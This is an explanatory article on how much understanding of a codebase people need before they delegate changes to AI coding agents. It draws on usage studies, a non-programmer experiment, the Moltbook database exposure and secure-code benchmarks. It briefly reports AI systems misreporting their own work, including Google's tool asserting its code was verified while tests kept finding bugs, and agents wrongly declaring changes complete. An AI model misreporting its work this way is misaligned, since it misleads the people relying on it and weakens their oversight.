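# How much of a codebase a person must understand before delegating changes to AI coding agents

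## Background: what is delegated, and what a person can understand about a codebase

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (a software project's source code, tests and configuration), edits its files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two popular examples. A person gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language and the agent writes the code, so people can now change software they have not read, or could not read. This raises the practical question of how much of the codebase they must still understand for the change to be safe. Programmers faced a milder form of this question long before agents, since hardly anyone who works on a large codebase has ever known all of it. *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of how newcomers find their way in unfamiliar code, points out that programmers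 often understand a program only partially because they read only the code that bears on their task.

### The working loop

In a hypothetical example, a small online shop sells through a website and a phone app. Its sales manager tells a coding agent, "give returning customers 10% off".

The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The programmer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, describes this as tools that run in a loop towards a goal. The model can only produce text, so the program runs the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's agent. The program sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool, e.g., to list the files in a folder. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and sends it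 all to the model again. A single instruction can set off hundreds of these rounds.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups the rounds into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In the shop, the agent would search the files for words such as "total" and "customer", read the ones that look relevant, and edit one or more. Then it would run the project's tests, which are small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with an expected value. One of these might be an acceptance test, which checks that the software does what the person asked for, however the code does it. Here it would check that a returning customer with an €80 basket pays €72. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits again and reruns the test.

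The loop stops when the model sends a closing message instead of another tool request. Bolin describes the work at that point as complete "from the agent's perspective". Anthropic's *Loop engineering* likewise says that the loop stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. Nothing outside the agent has confirmed that judgement, except any tests the project contains.

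The rest is up to a person, who can view the agent's edits as a diff, a display of the lines a change adds and removes. In a team, the change normally becomes a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can check before someone merges it into the codebase. Whoever merges it may have read every line of the diff, skimmed it, tried out the program, or checked only whether the tests passed.

The agent starts with limited knowledge of the shop. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that the model retains nothing between prompts, so the surrounding program has to replay the conversation each time. When a conversation outgrows the space available, Claude Code replaces the earlier exchanges with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in an instruction file, a project file such as CLAUDE.md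 or AGENTS.md that the agent receives as standing instructions, but this helps only if somebody knows the rules well enough to write them down.

By late 2026, agents working in this loop can complete long tasks. In November, the evaluation nonprofit METR reported that the strongest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in October. The two figures measure different things. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its measure as of May 2026, when the tasks were self-contained and had clear success criteria, and the human times were those of someone like a new hire or a freelance contractor. METR cautions that comparing the models with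 somebody who already knows the project would be different.

### Three kinds of understanding

Familiarity with a project can mean several things, and the shop's staff divide them up.

The sales manager has domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the problem the software serves rather than of its code. The manager knows that a customer counts as returning after one paid order, and that the 10% discount covers the goods but not the €5 delivery charge, so an €80 basket should cost €77 delivered. An agent that took 10% off the whole bill would arrive at €76.50, and a programmer who didn't know the shop's policy would have no reason to object. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people mostly decide what to build and leave the agent to decide how. It gives the similar example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python, but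 can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual month-end case.

The shop's technical lead has architectural understanding, which means knowing a system's parts, what each is responsible for and how data moves between them. The lead knows that the website and the phone app both send their orders to an order service, a program on the shop's server that records each order and charges the customer's card. The lead can know this without having opened the files recently. Some experienced developers now work this way by choice. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), an analysis of four practitioners' writing about their methods, notes that the developer Peter Steinberger does not read the code and knows only the system's architecture and overall design.

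A contractor who joined yesterday may have neither of these and still be good at code reading, the ability to follow source code and say what it will do. The contractor can read the lines that calculate the discount and say that they multiply the total by 0.9, and for which customers. But the contractor may not know whether the phone app ever runs those lines, or even that there is a phone app.

Researchers have tried to define the last of these abilities. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) adopts a definition of comprehension as the "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code", judged relative to the task at hand, and measures it by how many errors people find in a piece of code and how quickly they find them. *GazePrinter* treats code comprehension as a subset of program comprehension, which can also include architecture, documentation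 and diagrams. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on older research to distinguish implementation-level knowledge, such as how a feature works in the code, from architecture-level knowledge of a system's major parts. Both distinctions concern the software itself, so they leave out the manager's knowledge of who counts as a returning customer, which is needed to get the discount right.

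### Placement and data representation

The instruction "Give returning customers 10% off" leaves open two decisions that every implementation requires, and the agent makes them if the person does not. One is placement, which means choosing the file, component or layer where a piece of code belongs. The other is data representation, which means choosing how the software structures and stores information, for example as named fields or as a plain list of text.

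Suppose the agent puts the discount in the web page. The page reduces the €80 total to €72, displays the new price and sends it to the order service, which charges that amount. The manager logs in as a returning customer, sees the right price and approves the change. But the phone app doesn't run the web page's code, so the same customer pays €80 there. If returning customers place 400 orders of this size through the app each month, the shop overcharges them by 400 × €8, or €3,200 a month.

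Copying the rule into the app would stop the complaints but leave the shop with two discount rules. When the manager later asks for 15%, an agent that finds only the copy in the web page will produce a price of €68 on the website and €72 in the app. If the rule had been put in the order service, the website and the app would both have had it from the first day, and one edit would change it for both. The technical lead might state this as an invariant, a rule that every change must keep true: only the order service calculates what a customer pays. Someone can work out that invariant without reading any code, but hardly without knowing that the order service exists.

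Mistakes in how data is represented are less visible. Suppose the shop's database stores prices as text. Software sorts text character by character from the left, as a dictionary does, so "100" comes before "20" because "1" comes before "2". A customer who sorts products by lowest price sees the €100 item first, then the €20 item, then the €9 item. Comparisons fail for the same reason. If delivery is free from €85, a customer pays for delivery on a €100 order, because "1" comes before "8", but not on a €9 order.

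This fault is awkward because so much continues to work. If the manager tries the sorting with products at €20, €35 and €80, the list comes out in the correct order, because text and numbers sort alike as long as every price has the same number of digits. The discount may also work, because JavaScript, the usual language of web pages, converts text to a number when it multiplies, so 10% off "80" gives 72. But when it adds two values and either is text, it joins them end to end, so adding a delivery charge stored in the database as "5" turns 72 into "725".

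Moving code usually fixes a misplaced rule. A poor representation is harder to undo, because the shop must also convert every price it has already saved and find every part of the system that reads them.

### What "safe" covers

A delegated change is safe if it does what the person asked, breaks nothing else, opens no security hole, loses no data and leaves code that can still be changed. Without help, people who cannot read code can check a change only by using the program and seeing what happens. Some people who can read code have chosen to rely on the same check. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for directing an agent by results alone, without reading the code it writes. In the post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy says he no longer reads the diffs. Many people have since stretched the term to cover all programming with agents.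 In *Vibe Coding*, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) argues that it should not include programmers who let a model write all their code but review it and attend to its structure.

Using the program is a good way to check whether a change does what the person asked, at least in the cases they think to try. The manager can log in, fill a basket and read the price. Fowler warns that generated software may still behave incorrectly in ways the user does not notice. The sorted list of two-digit prices is an example.

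It is harder to check by hand whether the change has broken anything else, because the person has to guess where to look. An agent may introduce errors in parts of the code that it had no reason to change. Sahni and colleagues use the example of a developer who asks for a confirmation email after a catering request and then has to check whether the agent also altered the login or payment components. The email arrives whether or not the agent altered them. Acceptance tests for the older features help a good deal because the agent can rerun all of them after every edit, but they cover only what somebody thought to test.

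A person learns very little about software's security from ordinary use. In the shop, the order service charged whatever total the web page sent. A customer with modest technical skill could change that total before it left the browser and pay €1 for an €80 basket, while the manager and every other honest customer saw a shop that worked. Understanding the architecture is enough to suspect the flaw, because the server accepts a price from the customer's own machine, but confirming it requires reading the code or deliberately trying to cheat.

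People using the software may notice data loss, but often too late. Say the shop asks an agent to convert its text prices to numbers, and 30 of 5,000 entries read "on request". A careless conversion leaves those 30 empty, and nobody notices until a customer opens one of the pages. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can go back, but it does not do this for databases and other remote systems. For those, the user has to decide beforehand what the agent may do without asking, which requires knowing that the instruction will affect the database.

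A person cannot check the last condition by using the software. If a shop's code contains two copies of its discount rule, the shop behaves exactly as it would with one copy until the percentage changes. Opinions differ on how much this will continue to matter, since a sufficiently capable agent might find and repair both copies unprompted. Fowler accepts that more capable models may cope with even very tangled code, but thinks that, so far, well-structured software makes the work easier for models as well as people.

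## Anthropic's study of 400,000 coding sessions: do people outside software succeed?

The shop's sales manager knows what a returning customer should pay but cannot read the code that charges the card. The largest study that bears on how such people do with a coding agent is by Anthropic, which sells one. Published in June 2026, it analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions held by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Its main findings were that people in other occupations succeed almost as often as software engineers, and that understanding the problem matters more than a background in coding.

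### How Anthropic measured expertise and success

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the transcripts by written criteria. A model used this way is called a classifier. The researchers saw only totals covering many users, not the transcripts themselves.

One classifier inferred the user's occupation, choosing among 23 groups from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It used clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents a person mentioned, and was told not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job. A lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in contracts therefore counts as a lawyer. The classifier inferred an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

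Another classifier rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed instructions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they tended to correct the agent or the reverse. The rating measures expertise in the task at hand, so even a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would get a low rating.

The study measured success with a classifier, which used the whole transcript to label whether the person had done what they set out to do. The strictest measure, "verified success", also requires at least one piece of hard evidence in the transcript: passing tests, a matching pull request or commit (a saved set of changes to the codebase), or the user's explicit confirmation.

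The shop's misplaced discount would meet that standard, because the existing tests pass and the manager sees the right price on the website and types "perfect, thanks". The transcript doesn't show that the phone app still overcharges.

Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. The labels for expertise and success are harder to check. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on most sessions, and says sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

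### What the sessions showed

A classifier also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Under this definition, where code goes and how data is represented are mostly execution decisions, so the agent makes them in a typical session.

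In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Most sessions without verified success therefore achieved part of the aim, or left no hard evidence that they had achieved all of it. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than it. Anthropic suggests that management skills may help in directing an agent, but also that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, which counts as verification.

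Expertise made a bigger difference than occupation. The rates below are adjusted for the session's kind, subject, estimated value and month, and for whether the user worked in software. A session "hit trouble" if its transcript contained clear evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests or repeated attempts at the same thing. An "abandoned" session is one that hit trouble and failed without producing any code.

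| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

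Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of a subject brings most of the benefit. Comparing recovery rates in troubled sessions takes some care, because experts get into trouble less often and on more valuable work, which is presumably harder. Anthropic says this may explain part of the gap. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so if the adjustment missed some of that difficulty, expertise contributes more than the table shows.

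### From occupation to code reading

Anthropic infers that agents are making a coding background less relevant to successful programming. The study did not measure who could read code, which is the main reason it cannot support the stronger conclusion that people who direct agents do not need to read it.

Occupation is a poor substitute for such a measure. Many scientists, engineers and financial analysts write programs, and the Bureau's management group includes managers of computer departments, many of them former programmers. The 29% average could therefore hide a large difference between people who can read code and people who can't. The real split is unknown, but if 70% of the sessions outside software came from people who can read code, and these people matched the software group's 34%, the remaining 30% of sessions would need a success rate of only about 17% to produce the overall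 average (0.7 × 34 + 0.3 × 17 ≈ 29).

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a survey of 162 people who build software this way, suggests that the problem is real. It compared equal groups of professional developers, novice developers and "non-developers", who reported no formal training or professional experience in programming. Of the non-developers, 46% said they never coded without AI; the rest did at least some coding of their own. The three groups held similar opinions of AI-written code, including that it can look right and behave wrongly. But non-developers were more likely to say they gave up on debugging because they could not understand the code, which fits the abandoned sessions in Anthropic's data. About 45% of professionals said they always checked code before using it, and the only people who reported never checking were non-developers. Once the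 analysis accounted for how long people had used these tools and how many hours they spent coding with and without them, group no longer predicted any of these differences. People who did more coding of their own checked more often, regardless of group. The answers are self-reported, but they suggest that practice with code matters, rather than job title.

A different weakness is that the expertise rating combines domain knowledge with architectural understanding, and probably with some code reading. Anthropic describes it as a measure of domain expertise, and its example of an accountant who knows the reconciliation rules fits that description. But its example of an expert conversation shows deep knowledge of the codebase and its technical environment. A sales manager who states the discount policy exactly and a technical lead who names the service that should implement it could both earn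 a high score, so the study cannot show which kind of knowledge produced the better results.

The expertise rating also comes from the same transcript as the outcome. If an agent goes wrong for reasons unrelated to the user, the user may get confused and the agent may correct them, and both would make the user look less expert. Some of the link between expertise and success could therefore exist because problems in a session lower the rating.

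People also chose their own tasks, and someone who cannot read code may stick to jobs whose results are easy to see. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, 28% of non-developers used AI coding for work, compared with 69% of professionals, and non-developers more often used it for hobbies. Anthropic compares sessions of similar type and value, but says this only partly solves the problem. Similar success rates therefore do not mean that the two groups would do equally well on the same task, such as a change to a payment system.

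Finally, Anthropic was studying its own product and used one of its models to rate conversations with another. This need not have skewed the results, and the poor figures for novices do not make the product look good. But if the agent wrongly reports that a change is complete, the classifier has little besides the same transcript from which to detect the error, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private.

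### After the session ends

Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards, so it has no figures for later defects, security holes or the effort needed for the next change. A good first result is weak evidence about any of these. In one student experiment, novices matched experts on a first task but understood less of the code.

Some of Anthropic's examples come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers. A model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. The researchers could also follow the code a little further than Anthropic could, and they found that only 59% of what the agents produced survived into commits. The agents rewrote some of the rest, and the developers changed or discarded the remainder.

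Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for patterns associated with security weaknesses, before and after each commit. It flagged 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when an agent had written more than 99% of a session's committed code, and 0.12 when people had written all of it. These warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and agents may have been writing different kinds of code from people. Baumann and colleagues call the agent-written sessions "vibe coding", but they compared sessions by who wrote the code, and some of those developers may have read every line. Still, the figures show that a session can go well for the user and leave a weakness behind, as happened on a larger scale at Moltbook, a public service whose owner wrote none of its code.

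Other faults are visible on the screen, but only to someone who knows where to look. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial app builder Lovable each make four web applications from the same scripted prompts. They compared the results with expectations written beforehand and found 23 distinct failures. In one of the applications, an image gallery, all three systems stored a user's favourites by their position on the page instead of by image, so after a reload the favourites could point to different pictures. This mistake in data representation is visible only when someone returns to the page later.

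In an application for scheduling workshop speakers, an early prompt said that a speaker could occupy only one slot. A later prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot, and after that change, with all three systems, the software no longer enforced the first rule. The application still worked, and a user trying out the new feature would have had no reason to retest the old rule.

Vir and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require reading code. The user points to parts of the screen and states what should follow from an action, e.g. that pressing "Apply" must change the saved total. Their tool then traces the code to check whether that rule holds. It caught all 30 faults the researchers planted, while the best of three language models caught 26. The user still has to think of the rule, and the researchers did not test the tool with non-programmers.

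### An experiment with people who could not program

The Anthropic study does not show how well people do when they are known to have no coding background. Feldman and Anderson (2024), in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, tested this directly in late 2023 with 67 undergraduates at two American colleges. They excluded anyone who had taken a course with weekly programming tasks or belonged to a programming club.

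Each participant received four small tasks from introductory Python courses. Participants could have copied a written description, so the researchers showed only example inputs and the correct outputs. Participants described in English what the program should do, and OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model that shares its name with the company's current agent, wrote it. The website ran tests on the code and showed which tests failed. Participants could revise their description and try again as often as they liked, or move on.

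The non-programmers solved an average of 1.4 of the four tasks. The experiment reused the design of *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), whose 120 participants had all completed one introductory course. Those students solved an average of 2.6 tasks of the same kind. The non-programmers submitted 3.5 descriptions per task to the students' 2.75, so they were not giving up early. One non-programmer submitted 90 descriptions and solved two tasks.

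Luck played a part in the successes. Language models can produce different code from the same description, so Feldman and Anderson ran each one 20 more times on another model. The non-programmers' descriptions produced correct code in 8.8% of these runs and the students' in 26%. Even the non-programmers' successful descriptions worked only 42% of the time.

One task asked for the number of "&" characters in a list of short strings. Ten of the 11 non-programmers who attempted it succeeded at once, mostly by asking the model to count the symbols. Their descriptions were more reliable than those of the students, who tended to describe the data's structure and get it wrong.

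The same 11 people then tried to get the model to add up numbers from lines of text such as "salty, frozen yogurt, 10", with tabs in place of the commas. None of their 63 descriptions worked, although Feldman and Anderson judged 29 of them adequate. One participant asked the model to "add values at the end of each line and output the sum", which a person would have understood. The code had to split each line at the tabs and convert the last piece from text into a number, but the model did not infer this from the request. The shop's prices stored as text pose a similar problem.

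Revising the descriptions did not help much. Participants tried synonyms and were surprised when these changed the model's output, and 28 of the 67 mentioned trouble with wording. Few mentioned the code on their screens, and those who did said they could not understand it. About a quarter of the students who had taken one course looked at the code before the test results, and students used the code to decide what to change in their descriptions.

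### What later agents changed

Codex wrote one function for each description and had no access to the earlier attempts, so the participant had to interpret the failure and find better words. A current agent does much of that work itself by repeatedly testing and editing its code. Given the ice cream data, it could open the file and see the tabs. The result of 1.4 out of four is therefore a poor guide to what non-programmers can do in 2026.

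The website also told participants reliably whether the code was right, using tests that somebody else had written. Agents have not fully taken over that job. Nguyen and colleagues provided the tests partly because many beginners in an earlier study had accepted incorrect code and moved on. An agent can write tests too, but Vir and colleagues point out that tests generated from existing code tend to record what the code does, which may not be what it should do. In the shop, an agent that had misunderstood the discount policy could write a test that expects €76.50, and the test would pass.

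Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current agent and people who cannot program. The closest 2026 study is Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su's *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, in which 100 students in Zurich asked an agent to copy or extend small sample applications, such as a meal planner. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and the website they used hid all the code. The students could explore the finished application first, so differences in domain knowledge should have mattered little.

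The students also took tests of computer science and writing. Computer science scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the quality of the finished applications, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in quality. Writing scores had a correlation of 0.29. After the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, computer science scores still predicted quality (0.28), but the link with writing was too weak to distinguish from chance.

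The computer science test partly measured code reading, since some questions asked people to follow short programs and say what they do. But the code was hidden during the task, so nobody could have used that skill to check the agent's work. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science training may instead help people break a problem into parts, or give them more exact vocabulary for their instructions. If so, some of what Anthropic's classifier scored as domain expertise may be a habit that people pick up by learning to program. Thorgeirsson's study is correlational, and because all of its participants had taken an introductory computing course, it cannot show how someone without one would do.

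Other research does little to fill the gap. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, classified 78% of its 144 sources as aimed at novices or non-programmers. It recorded each source's intended audience but did not compare groups, so it could not report how novices and experts differ.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a professor of primary education with no background in software who used Google's tool to build an application. The professor wrote the specification, had the tool build the application, then tested it and had the faults corrected, all in Romanian. The case shows that a person without a software background can succeed if they are willing to write a specification and test against it, but it doesn't show how often others fail.

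In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), a non-developer did about 80% of the work on a moderately complex application and a developer did the rest. Repeated rounds of testing revealed mistakes in both the architecture and the code, although the output of Google's tool included an assurance in every round that its code was verified. The two report that the final software was free of bugs.

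## Moltbook: a public service whose owner wrote none of its code

In late January 2026, a social network called Moltbook became famous within days. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people watched. Matt Schlicht had built it with AI. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security firm Wiz, quotes his announcement that he had not written a single line of code and had supplied only "a vision for the technical architecture". On 31 January, Wiz told Schlicht that anyone on the internet could read and rewrite the site's database.

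### What was open, and how the repair went

Wiz's researchers looked through the JavaScript that the site sends to every visitor's browser and, within minutes, found the database's address and a key to it. Without logging in, they used the key to query the database and got back the access tokens of the site's best-known agents. A token works like a password, so a stranger could have posted as any of those agents.

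About 4.75 million records were open, including 1.5 million of these tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of the conversations, agents had exchanged keys to OpenAI's services, so the leak reached beyond Moltbook. The records also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents.

Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC and confirmed the final fix at 01:00, just under three hours later. The repair took four attempts. The first closed the tables that held the agents' tokens and their owners' details, and the second closed the private messages and some other tables. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit posts, and proved it by rewriting one. The third fix stopped that. Six minutes later Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for a forthcoming product, and the fourth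 fix closed them.

Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault and offered to help. In 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, O'Reilly says Schlicht replied, "I'm just going to give everything to AI. So send me whatever you have." Giving a report to AI may be a reasonable way to repair a fault that somebody has already described, but it does not address faults that nobody has reported.

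### Why every screen still worked

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets web pages query them directly. The page needs a key to do this, and because it runs in the visitor's browser, every visitor receives the key too. This is by design, and Wiz explains that the key normally does little more than identify the project. Access rules in the database, which Supabase calls Row Level Security, protect the data by limiting which records each requester may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the public key could access the whole database.

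Suppose the online shop from the earlier examples keeps 5,000 orders in a database of this kind, and a customer logs in to look at her own three. The page requests the orders that carry her customer number and displays them. If the database has a rule that customers may read only their own orders, it will return only those three, even if the page requests more. If the rule is missing, the page still displays only three, because it requested only three, so the sales manager could press every button in the shop without seeing any difference. But a stranger who copies the key and requests orders without specifying a customer number receives all 5,000.

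The opposite mistake, a rule that is too strict, is easy to notice because the customer's page comes up empty and she complains. Testing by use therefore catches rules that block too much but misses those that block too little. It may even make matters worse. If a person tells an agent that the orders page is empty and accepts the first version that shows orders, that version may have removed the rule.

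### What the owner needed to know

The owner could usefully have asked, "What stops a stranger who has the key in our web page from reading or changing each table?" Architectural understanding is enough to ask this, as it was with the shop's order service, which accepted a price from the browser without checking it. Everything sent to a browser is public, so access must be restricted in the database itself. The owner could also have made a first check of the answer without reading code, by telling the agent to send requests to every table as a logged-out stranger and list what came back. The four rounds of repair showed that such a check has to cover every table and test changing data as well as reading it.

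Schlicht claimed a vision of the architecture, and may well have known that the site consisted of web pages and a database. That knowledge was not enough, because the fault lay in what the database would accept from the web pages. A person can miss this while understanding the rest of the system correctly.

The owner also had to supply some domain knowledge, namely that posts on Moltbook were meant to be public and that messages and email addresses were meant to be private. Anyone who ran the site would know that, but it has to be written into the access rules.

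Other security faults do require someone to read the code. At iximiuz Labs, for example, a developer reviewing an agent's work found a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers.

### An app that a colleague inspected

Moltbook's fault appears to be common. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying the firm had found the same fault in many other vibe-coded applications.

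Stack Overflow's *A new worst coder has entered the chat* (2025) describes a smaller case. A writer at the company, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, made an app without technical skills. The writer did not know where to find the terminal, the window for typing commands to a computer. In one sentence, the writer asked Bolt, a commercial app builder, for a Reddit app "like Yelp but for bad bathrooms". Bolt produced a first version in about ten minutes, but the app could not save a review. For the next 45 minutes or so, the writer pasted error messages back into Bolt without understanding them. Eventually the app worked, and colleagues began to review bathrooms.

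One colleague, Ryan Donovan, opened the app in a browser and used the inspect function, which shows what a page has loaded and what it sends. Without looking at the project's code, Donovan saw that nothing protected the stored data. The writer could have used the same function but would not have known what to look for.

The writer's programmer friends did read the code, and found different problems. It was cluttered and hard to follow, one component was far too large, and there were no unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. The writer took the comment about unit tests to mean that the friend could not tell whether the components made sense. So even a correct report was of limited use to someone who did not know the terms, although Bolt could act on such comments when the writer passed them on. The data in this app was unimportant, but the writer worried that people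 might build something similar to hold addresses and dates of birth.

### How often agents write working but insecure code

Two cases cannot show how common the problem is. To measure that, researchers give agents a feature to build, then test separately whether the feature works and whether it resists an attack.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* with a benchmark called SusVibes. They searched open-source projects for features that a programmer had written with a security hole that was later fixed. In each of 186 cases, they took the version before the fix, removed the feature, and had a model write a request that described only what the feature should do. An agent then had to rebuild it. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked. Another, based on tests that the programmers had added with the fix, checked for the original hole.

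The agent that produced working code most often, which used Claude Sonnet 4, did so for 57% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. One task involved the password-checking function in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The agent's version replied at once if an account had no usable password. An attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames existed, while people who logged in normally would notice nothing.

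These tasks come from code where human programmers had already made a mistake, so neither the four-in-five figure nor the later results show the rate for ordinary code.

Agents have improved since. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, tracks commercial agents on SusVibes tasks in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) leaderboard. Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) adds newer models. Unlike the users imagined in SusVibes, Endor tells the agents to follow good security practice. It also removes solutions that a model had evidently memorised from the original project. All four models below ran in Claude Code.

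| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (run in February 2026) | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 50% |

Secure results rose sixfold in about seven months. Yet a person who accepts any code that works would accept insecure code from Fable 5.1 on half the tasks, more often than from Sonnet 4, because Sonnet 4 failed visibly on most tasks and the person would have rejected those attempts. As agents get better at making features work, a larger share of the remaining failures don't show up when someone uses the software.

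Other measurements agree. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran leading models on SusVibes in October, and each model's task pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher for functional tests than for security tests. Stronger models were more secure overall. But *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) notes that the gap can persist if functional performance improves almost as fast as security, and it found no significant narrowing in Google's newest models when they had a single attempt.

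*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, helps to explain which faults remain. It turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, from filling in one function to rebuilding a large part of a project. The selection favoured difficult cases, and the security tests carry out the attack on the running program. Six current agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

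The agents did best on memory safety, securing 34% of those tasks, compared with 18% of the access control tasks. Memory safety depends on checks inside the code being written, such as making sure that data fits the space reserved for it. On information exposure, where the software reveals data it should withhold, the six agents together succeeded once in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that good agents include local checks because careful code has them anyway, but that agents cannot tell from the code who may see which data. The Moltbook fault also concerned who could see which data.

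Asking for security helps more than it used to. Zhao and colleagues found that even naming the exact type of weakness raised the secure share only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Wu and colleagues added a single sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities", and GPT-5.6 Sol's secure share rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, while a fourth gained only one. Newer models can evidently write more secure code than they do by default, so asking is worthwhile even for a person who knows nothing about security. The added sentence hardly helped with information exposure, though. To prevent that, the person has to say which data is private, and a sales manager can do this better than an agent.

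### Can a scanner or a second agent take the owner's place?

Reviewing everything by hand is expensive. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculates that Fable 5.1's run on Endor's tasks cost $672 and produced 156 working changes, 67 of them secure. Identifying those 67 requires checking all 156, which costs $7,800 at half an hour each and $100 an hour. Endor has a commercial interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is sound, and most owners of small sites could not do the review themselves.

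Wiz, which sells security tools, would rather automate the precautions. An AI assistant that sets up a Supabase database could turn on the access rules by default, and the service that puts the site online could scan it for exposed credentials and unsafe settings. Such a scan would very probably have caught the Moltbook fault, since the researchers found it from outside in minutes with a method a program can repeat.

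There is also evidence that agents can find such faults by reasoning about the code. In one of Endor's tasks, the home-automation program Home Assistant had once served its error log without requiring a login, so anyone on the network could read it. Compagna reports that Fable 5.1 noticed this while reading the surrounding code and put the log behind the login, which no other agent on the leaderboard had done. In an informal test described in *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities*, a developer asked several models to review a system whose web page exposed a credential that the server trusted. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found this and recognised it as the main risk. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, the best model scored 80% in November.

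Models do worse when they have to search application code and are penalized for false alarms. The top model in Vercel's *DeepsecBench* scored 35.58 on a measure that combines the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that were correct. An owner who cannot read code would struggle to tell real warnings from false ones and would not know what the scan had missed.

Older, pattern-matching scanners can make generated code look much more secure than it is. Kadam cites a re-evaluation in which they overstated its security by 7 to 21 times, and 37% to 60% of the code they passed as secure did not work. Kadam also compared 29 techniques for making generated code more secure against a baseline that generated several versions and picked the best. Twenty-three of the techniques produced fewer scanner warnings than the baseline, but only six produced more code that was both working and secure.

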